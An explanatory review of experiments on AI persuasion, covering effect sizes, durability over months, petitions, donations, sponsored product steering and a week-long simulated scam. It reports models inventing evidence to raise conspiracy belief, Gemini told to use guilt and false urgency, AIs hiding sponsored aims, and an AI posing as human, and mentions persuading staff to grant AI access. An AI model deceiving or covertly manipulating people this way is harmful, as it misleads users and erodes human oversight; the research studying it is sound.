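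The researchers used a statistical model to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personal details. They estimate an effect of 15.9 points for these combinations, against 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the estimate was 26.1 points, about a quarter of the scale. That is a large shift for one conversation, but it depends on deliberately combining everything that worked, and it would move someone who was firmly opposed, at 20, only to just below the midpoint.

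### Whether the claims have to be true

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the *Levers* study, about 81% of claims were accurate overall, compared with 70% in the most persuasive combinations. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its overall share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

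False claims may themselves make a model more persuasive, because it can invent whatever evidence suits its argument. Or they may be a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. In one test, the researchers told a large model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers found better evidence by comparing conditions with the same total number of claims. Those with more false claims were not more persuasive, so a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one.

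The 2026 contest had a similar result. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, the R² fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the number of claims predicts persuasion better when false ones are included. Participants failed to notice the false claims. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

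Questions about government policy usually have real evidence on both sides, so a persuader rarely needs to invent any. Conspiracy theories are a harder test. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Some of the same researchers had shown in 2024 that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and the new experiments also tested whether AI can increase it. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

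A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size could easily be chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, did about as well in both directions and almost never refused. The study had no control group, but earlier studies with this method had found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

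On average, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. But large changes were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Those 7% are among the people in this research who came closest to being one-shotted. In the second experiment, one participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant finished 99% confident. The model then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, which lowered the participant's confidence to 10%. On average, corrections also left people less convinced than they had been at the start, although the corrections came immediately after the falsehoods and from the same kind of source.

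In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued against the theories, its effect hardly changed, at 11.0 points, but when it argued for them, its effect dropped to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only about two thirds of what it was without the restriction.

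This fits the *Levers* result. Lying adds little when there are plenty of true claims to choose from. But fewer true claims support a false conclusion, so a persuader that isn't allowed to make claims up loses much of its power. It can still mislead people by picking true facts and leaving out the context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

Among newer models, more lying didn't necessarily mean more persuasion. With permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points with 82% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89% false. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that usually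 won't follow such an instruction, but the developers of the other three had not done so.

### Persuading without understanding the listener

A skilled human persuader is supposed to work out what the other person knows and wants, and then say what will move them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game to test whether a model does this. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand people in terms of what they believe and want.

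In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. There are nine facts about the proposals, and the target doesn't know all of them. The target will choose the persuader's favourite only after hearing two particular facts, and only if two others stay hidden. Revealing everything therefore fails. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

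(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then choosing both useful ones. With the best choice, n = 6, the persuader wins only 7.5% of the time. To do better, the persuader has to ask the target what it knows and wants.

OpenAI's model o3 was good at using information about its target but bad at finding it out. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 won 6% of games and human persuaders won 29%. The model asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts. When the screen showed what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 65% of games and humans won 22%.

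People then took the program's place, playing someone with assigned preferences. Without seeing those preferences, o3 now won 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though the difference could be due to chance. It asked less than one question every two games. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. When people acted on their own preferences, o3 won 43% of games without seeing those preferences, and human persuaders again did no better.

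The samples are small, with 43 and 23 games for o3 in the two conditions with hidden preferences, and o3 dates from 2025. Some of its success also came from people volunteering what they wanted, which the program never did. But the results show that a model can persuade people without first working out what they are thinking. In the last experiment, o3 won 17 of 18 games once it could see what people wanted. This doesn't contradict the small benefit of personal details in political conversations, because the game makes such knowledge unusually valuable. But it is a warning that a model might become more persuasive by learning to ask good questions, and not only by adding facts.

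Current models tend to argue from facts and logic even when they aren't told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) analysed simulated conversations on everyday subjects such as marketing and mental health. Logical arguments appeared in 69% of the models' replies, compared with 23% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The Reddit commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

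### Is there a phrase that overturns a mind?

The advantage researchers have measured so far seems to come from the volume of argument, not from finding the right words, as Musk's "one-shotted" suggests a superintelligence would. Holding replies to about 50 words and slowing them down removed the AI's whole lead over the debaters, even though a devastating sentence would easily fit within that limit. If a few replies were vastly more powerful than the rest, a reward model choosing among a dozen or more at every turn should sometimes have found one, but it added only 2.3 points to open models and less than one to commercial models.

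Neither result rules out such a phrase. A sentence that appears in only one reply in a million would almost certainly not turn up in a dozen replies from an ordinary model. The experiments also weren't a search for one. Models were mostly told to provide information, and that alone doesn't show that nothing else could work.

But volume is limited by how much people can read. The fast AI already sent about 1,900 words in a conversation of roughly 14 minutes. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained it about four points. Another four would presumably take another tripling, to more than 100 claims and, at the same density, about 5,700 words, which few people could read and answer in that time. To go much further, an AI would have to make each claim more persuasive or get people to come back for more conversations, and then the change would no longer come from a single conversation.

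## How long the effect of one conversation lasts

"One shot" could mean a single message, or a whole conversation in which the AI gets six or seven chances to answer objections. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two by having some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message from the AI. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. GPT-4.5's message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the messages, although their figures for GPT-4o imply nearly 50%. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so a minute of reading had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation that averaged nine minutes.

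A month later, the researchers asked the GPT-4o participants again. The conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0, so the conversation's lead had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.2. The message's later effect is uncertain (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5 points), so the two effects may still differ, but chance alone would rarely shrink the lead this much (p = 0.02).

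*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a similar pattern with factual misconceptions. Some people discussed myths with an AI tutor and others read a textbook's explanation. The tutor changed beliefs more at first, but its advantage shrank over two months, while the textbook's effect stayed fairly stable. Both groups still did better than a control group. In these two studies, the extra persuasion from talking with an AI faded faster than the persuasion that plain text could achieve.

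### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and skilled humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone the persuaders had talked to. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations, typically after ten. The table compares their results with the one-month results from the *Levers* study.

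| Persuasion on UK policy | Delay | Immediate effect (pp) | Later effect (pp) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: conversation with AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Contest: conversation with a human | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| *Levers*: conversation with AI, ten issues | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| *Levers*: conversation with AI, many issues | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
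| *Levers*: message from AI, ten issues | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

On average, a person whom the AI had moved from 50 to 63 was back at about 52. The AI's remaining effect is probably real, because its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's advantage over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

In the charity experiment, the AI originally raised much more than the professional canvassers. About four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave people a new £1 and let them choose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting difference is possible.

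About 31% of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments did not return for the second survey. This attrition would make the remaining effect look too large if people who regretted changing their minds avoided the survey, and too small if thoroughly convinced people lost interest and skipped it.

There is little sign that this happened. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human. Those who returned had originally moved by 12.9 points, about the same as participants in general, so they were not unusually hard or easy to persuade. The AI also kept its lead over the humans when Hackenburg and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and when they made pessimistic assumptions about who was missing. These checks can't show what the missing people think now.

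The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which limited their freedom to choose among analyses. A favourable choice of analysis could hardly produce a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9. It could matter more for the claim that the AI still has any effect, because the interval around the 1.9-point estimate extends down to 0.4 points.

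Election experiments found similar results over a shorter period. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* on experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points toward Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A third of these small shifts would be roughly one point.

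These effects seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, as in the *Levers* study's first month, the AI's 12.9 points in the contest would have shrunk after five months to

12.9 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.13 points,

and after ten months to about a thousandth of a point. The measured 1.9 is far above either. The two studies used different models and mostly different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change is much more durable than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the part that lasted. Some of the part that faded could still have been politeness.

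On average, then, one conversation about policy had nothing like the effect of a one-shot. But the published averages can't rule out that about 4% of people kept a shift of 50 points and everyone else went back to their old view, which would also produce an average of about 1.9 points.

### The conspiracy study

The best-known evidence for a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence suited to each person's case. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief fell even among people whose views were deeply entrenched, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

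The 20% is a relative fall, so someone who began 80% confident would drop 16 points to 64% and still think the theory more likely true than not. The typical believer became less sure but did not abandon the theory. This is still a larger shift than most in this research, and it was in beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change.

The journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper, a formal warning to readers about a possible problem. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that inconsistencies in the reporting and problems with the public dataset made some of the paper's exact values hard to reproduce. The researchers investigated and found that the paper and the published analysis had not applied the same screening criteria. These criteria determine which participants are included, so applying them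 differently can change the size of an effect. If they removed different kinds of people from the AI group and the control group, they could also undo the benefit of random assignment.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers told *Science* about the inconsistencies themselves and say their findings hold after a reanalysis. The abstract accompanying the correction data from Costello and colleagues still gives a fall of about 20% in conspiracy beliefs and an effect after two months. That is reassuring, but the researchers did the reanalysis themselves, and the exact figures deserve less confidence than they did in 2024. Other evidence, including the 2026 experiments on conspiracies, supports the general finding that AI can reduce such beliefs, but those experiments don't show how long the reduction lasts.

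### Why some effects last longer

Part of the difference comes from when researchers measured the effect. Two studies that report lasting changes waited only two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether a reflective conversation with an AI could make people more aware that they might be wrong. Scores rose by 0.187 points more among those who had the reflective conversation than in the control group, and the difference was the same two weeks later. But the interval around the change over those two weeks runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by almost half.

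*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found mixed results over the same two weeks. One model favoured a morality of rules and duties, and another favoured judging actions by their consequences. People who talked to the first model lost some but not all of their shift towards its view, while those who talked to the second had no clear loss. Each group had only about 60 people, so this difference could easily be chance. The paper concludes that people had internalised the arguments, but two weeks is a short test of that, given how much other effects fade in a month.

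The conspiracy effect was still there after two months, while most of the policy effect had gone after one, so timing doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is the kind of belief. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific claims, such as that a building could not have collapsed in a certain way. Someone who has learned what is wrong with those claims may have little reason to return to them. A view on tax or immigration also depends on values and loyalties, and the news and the person's friends keep pushing it back toward where it was.

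The AI tutor is evidence against this explanation, because it also corrected false factual beliefs and its effect faded noticeably. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* considers two possible reasons. The tutor may have made its explanations so easy to follow that people agreed without thinking them through, which would leave the belief with little support later. Or the effect of any single lesson may fade, whoever gives it. If easy agreement is the problem, a more capable AI could get more lasting results by making people work through the argument, but if all single lessons fade, even a much better explanation would need repeating.

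The contest offers some evidence against the idea that AI persuades only superficially. The AI's long, fast replies gave people less chance to question its claims than the humans' short, slow ones did. Psychologists have found that attitudes formed with less thought tend not to last as long, so the AI's effect should have faded faster. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Ordinary forgetting may matter more, since someone who reads 37 claims in a quarter of an hour will probably remember few of them ten months later, however carefully they thought at the time.

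None of these experiments isolates the cause. A direct test would randomly assign people to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy with the same model, then survey both groups again after the same delay.

### Repeated conversations

Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, so the effect of a single conversation may be a poor guide to how AI changes their views. Repeated conversations could renew the effect before it fades, or increase it if each one builds on the change made by the last. Either could change someone's mind more than any single conversation in these experiments did.

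Suppose a person has a conversation like those in the contest once a month for a year. If each one leaves a separate 1.9 points ten months later, the total is

12 × 1.9 ≈ 23 points,

nearly twice the immediate effect of one conversation. If the later conversations mostly repeat arguments the person already knows, the total could be little more than 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research, and no result from their experiments favours one of these assumptions over the other.

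Researchers have begun to study repeated conversations over several weeks. In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with one of four models, keeping the same topic for four weeks. The dataset tracks the same people's attitudes from one conversation to the next, whereas most experiments compare only one rating before a conversation with one after it. Four weeks is still short compared with the months over which the contest's effects faded.

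In another four-week experiment, reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in false items, but their accuracy on new items without the AI declined from week to week. This decline in skill doesn't show that the AI became more persuasive. But people who get worse at checking claims on their own might come to rely more on the AI's judgement, which would give later conversations more influence.

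Repetition can also work against the persuader. In the quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over human persuaders shrank with repeated interactions, while the humans stayed as persuasive as before. An AI that needs many conversations to change someone's mind also gives that person more chances to catch it in a lie.

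## Whether people act on what a model tells them

In the joke that Musk's word comes from, people quit their jobs and leave their partners, but most experiments on AI persuasion only ask people to mark their opinions on a slider. A few recent experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition, gave away money, picked a particular product or installed an app after talking to a model. The models often changed these choices, but the stakes were low in every case.

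### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A model then spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign, without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

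To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, talking to the persuader made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, in March 2026, it made them 19.7 points more likely to sign, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The researchers changed the models, some of the petitions and most of the instructions between the two experiments, so better models may not explain the rise. The effects were similar to or larger than those in other petition experiments the researchers reviewed, including some with face-to-face canvassing, though those earlier experiments varied a lot.

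The first experiment also measured other actions. People who had talked to the persuader gave 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could move it to another charity. In a dull task that earned the organisation 3 pence per click, they clicked 2.3 more times out of a possible 100, but that result depends on a single petition about child poverty.

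### Attitudes and actions

The models also made people more favourable to the petitions, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

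These correlations compare versions of the persuader, not individual people. Knowing which version changed attitudes most would not have helped predict which would get the most signatures. Someone who came to support a cause may still well have been more likely to sign.

Nearly everything researchers know about what makes a model persuasive comes from comparing effects on attitudes. The *Levers* study, for example, used such comparisons to find that instructions to give information work best and that personal details hardly help. If effects on attitudes don't predict effects on behaviour, a campaign that wants people to act could follow those findings and choose the wrong method, or overlook one that barely changes attitudes but does get people to act.

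The clearest example is the instruction to give facts about the issue, which in the second experiment was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points above the control group. Having people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to bigger ones raised it by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the techniques did best, at 23.7. Across versions, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (r = 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but not with signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

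The near-zero correlations rest on so few versions that they don't rule out a fairly strong relationship. With 15 versions, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The results for information are more convincing, because in both experiments information had a clear advantage in changing attitudes but none in getting people to sign.

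One likely reason for the difference is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters had less room to move on the attitude scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked and found that this doesn't explain the pattern.

A supporter who signs because a chatbot asked them to has changed their behaviour without changing their mind. That may matter in politics, where campaigns spend much of their effort getting sympathisers to act. But it is almost the opposite of being one-shotted, since the person already agreed with what they are doing.

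### Giving away a bonus

The charity experiment in the 2026 contest also measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people each talk to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a model about a neutral topic. They then gave each person a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

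Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations from the £1 bonus by 6.6p per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3p. Claude was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, while in the policy experiments AI was nearly twice as effective as canvassers at changing attitudes. At least in this comparison, AI was better than canvassers at changing both attitudes and behaviour.

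Claude's lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers came mostly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude, so even if each extra donor had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 pence. The rest must have come from people who would also have given to a canvasser, but less.

Giving away pennies may not predict how people make large decisions. The £1 was a bonus participants had only just received, and it was worth five minutes' pay at the rate they earned. Giving away 60 pence of it doesn't show that a person would agree to pay £20 a month. People have little reason to check what a persuader tells them when so little money is at stake. With a month's wages at stake, they might look the charity up, ask their partner or wait until the next day, and by then some of the effect might have faded. It was no longer detectable when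 the researchers offered people a new pound months later. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this limitation and call for research on large or recurring donations.

In the petition experiments, the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. Among people with £2 or £4, the persuader raised donations by 12 pence. If the two amounts were equally common, that is about 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% for all participants, so the proportion hardly fell as the bonus grew. But £4 is not much money, so this is weak evidence about larger sums.

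*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a larger sum. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to one of the advisers or to nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they decided to give. This is only weak evidence that persuasion fails at higher stakes, because the study was about advice and most participants could expect to win nothing.

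### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of decisions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They measured *propensity* and *efficacy* separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. A model could be high on one and low on the other.

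About a third of the participants talked to Gemini after it was given a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Another third talked to Gemini after it was told to use manipulative techniques. The rest read cards that argued for one side. Because the cards were persuasive too, the difference between the groups that talked to Gemini and the group that read cards is smaller than the full effect of a conversation.

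In the policy experiments, people could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus worth $3 in the US. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real $1 on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could spend part of their bonus on a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and participants learned this only at the end.

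The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on changing sides include only people who began on the other side.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
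| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where it had no detectable effect on behaviour. In policy, it clearly increased the share of people who agreed to sign, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. Gemini may have done worse in health partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were more persuasive than the cards in the other domains and so harder to outperform. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training.

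Gemini changed beliefs more than behaviour in policy and finance. When it was instructed to manipulate people, the share who changed their preferred fund was 30 percentage points higher than with the cards, but the share who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first leaves out people who already agreed. Participants also staked the bonus on their own final choice, even if Gemini had recommended a different one, so some of the 10 points may come from people who felt more confident after talking the decision through.

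In the policy conversations, Gemini was about as effective with only a hidden goal as it was with instructions to use manipulative techniques, although the instructions raised the share of its replies containing such a technique from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instructions helped in some other cases, most clearly in health, where 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% without them.

Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while beliefs changed more in conversations where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear or guilt mostly on people who were already resisting. The counts of each technique are also uncertain because another AI model identified them. It was about 95% accurate on clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of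 a set of harder ones.

Indian participants differed from Americans or Britons in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to agree to act and to give up money, but less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held. Americans were more likely than Britons to become more convinced on policy and to donate. But each national figure combines people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards. Indians may have been more willing to sign and pay regardless of who asked, so the result doesn't show that AI manipulates them more easily.

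### Choosing a product

The largest behavioural effect in this research comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, while others talked to one of five AI models.

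| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| AI that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI that promoted them and hid its intention | 40.7% |

Talking to an AI made little difference unless the AI had instructions to persuade. The warning and the labels may not have helped, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. An AI that hid its intention was less persuasive, but only 15% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22% when the AI promoted books openly but without labels.

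Few people have a firm preference among thousands of books, so an AI that steers their choice rarely has to change their mind. Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between the groups. They conclude that the AI had created genuine conviction, because people kept the books it had steered them to as often as books chosen without persuasion. But the average book cost $7.40 and about two thirds of people preferred a dollar, so most of them evidently didn't want their book very much, however they had chosen it.

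When people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

The AI's most effective technique seems to have been making the alternatives look worse. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the AI described the other books flatly or with caveats. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so the techniques may not have caused the choices. In the policy conversations, by contrast, the number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion. This difference is another reason not to assume that the same methods work for every kind of decision.

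### A week of texting

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated part of an investment scam in which criminals befriend their victims before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two strangers on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day each, without knowing that one was an AI. The AI ran mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, both strangers asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

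The humans the AI beat were university staff with six hours of training. Prada (2026) wrongly reported in the Vice article *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that the AI had beaten human scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of experience and, because gangs force many of them to work, much stronger reasons to succeed.

The result also rests on very few people, since the AI persuaded about ten and the humans four. Every volunteer was paired with both a human and the AI, so the evidence for a difference comes from those who did what only one of them asked. If all four people who followed the human's recommendation also followed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of the four did not, it gives p = 0.07, which most researchers would not count as a clear difference. The human recommended a puzzle game and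 the AI a productivity tool, so some people may simply have preferred the tool.

The study still suggests how an AI might win people over without giving them a lot of facts. To pass as human, the AI sent short messages with typing errors and waited before replying. In the contest over policy, similar limits on speed and length removed the AI's whole lead over expert debaters. In this study, the AI did at least as well as its human rivals by being attentive, and one volunteer described its company as "almost addictive". But this took a week of daily contact, so nobody in the study was won over in a single conversation.

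### How much was at stake

| Action | What a person could lose | Change with AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | A few minutes and some privacy | +12.8 and +19.7 pp | Neutral chat |
| Donating a bonus | £1 | +21.3% of the bonus | Neutral chat |
| Staking a bonus on an investment | 50 cents or 50 pence | +8 and +10 pp | One-sided cards |
| Choosing a sponsored e-book | A book they might have preferred | +38.8 pp | Search page |
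| Installing an app | A few minutes | +28 pp | Human partner |

These effects can't be ranked properly because the comparisons differ. They also can't be used to estimate how quickly persuasion weakens as the stakes rise, because the stakes are low in every row.

The evidence about more serious decisions is thin. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio after receiving a recommendation. Neither GPT-4o nor a written rationale from a GPT model measurably changed how closely they followed it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before a real medical visit. Those patients said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, but people often don't do what they intend. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice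 about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Musk's slang brings these kinds of decision to mind, but the evidence is self-reported.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* reports a randomised trial that measured whether 374 Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over got vaccinated. More people did so if their chatbot tailored its messages and used AI to answer their questions than if it gave standard information. The chatbot was partly scripted, and people used it four times over three months. The vaccine was free and health authorities already recommended it, so persuading people to get it was much easier than persuading them to act against their own interests.

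None of these experiments measured whether an AI can persuade someone to vote differently, hand over their savings, stop a medical treatment, quit a job or leave a partner. Nor did they test whether a model could persuade an employee to give it access it isn't supposed to have, the kind of persuasion that matters most for human control of AI. Some of these questions would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could follow donors who sign up for monthly payments, or let a model try to talk staff into breaking a rule in a realistic but harmless exercise. Others, such as whether a model can persuade someone to leave a partner, will probably remain untested because no ethics board would approve the experiment.

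## Who is persuaded, and whether knowledge protects them

When Musk wrote "I might be one of them", he implied that knowing a lot about AI, and expecting it to be persuasive, might not protect him. An average effect can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't show who was persuaded most. In the first two experiments of the contest with skilled humans, AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, but a minority could have moved much further.

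### How far individuals move

In their article on the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues give group averages but not how much individual changes varied. They have published their data, so other researchers could probably work this out. They do report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader.

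A person who moves from 45 to 55 on the scale has gone from opposition to support, so changing sides can take only a small shift. If opponents started out spread evenly between 0 and 50 and all moved by the same amount, a shift of 24 points would take 48% of them past the midpoint. If they all started between 35 and 50, a shift of about 7 points would have the same result. Some would also have crossed after a neutral chat. Only 1.9 points of the AI's average effect remained months later, so many of those who switched probably went back.

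The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues are more informative about large changes. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved by at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued for a theory. Even if each of them had moved by 60 points, they would account for only 4.2 points of the 13.6-point average rise, so most of the rise came from people who moved by less than 40 points.

### Differences between groups

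Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the AI's lead over humans varied with the type of participant. They divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 overlapping subgroups. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them, and the leads ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

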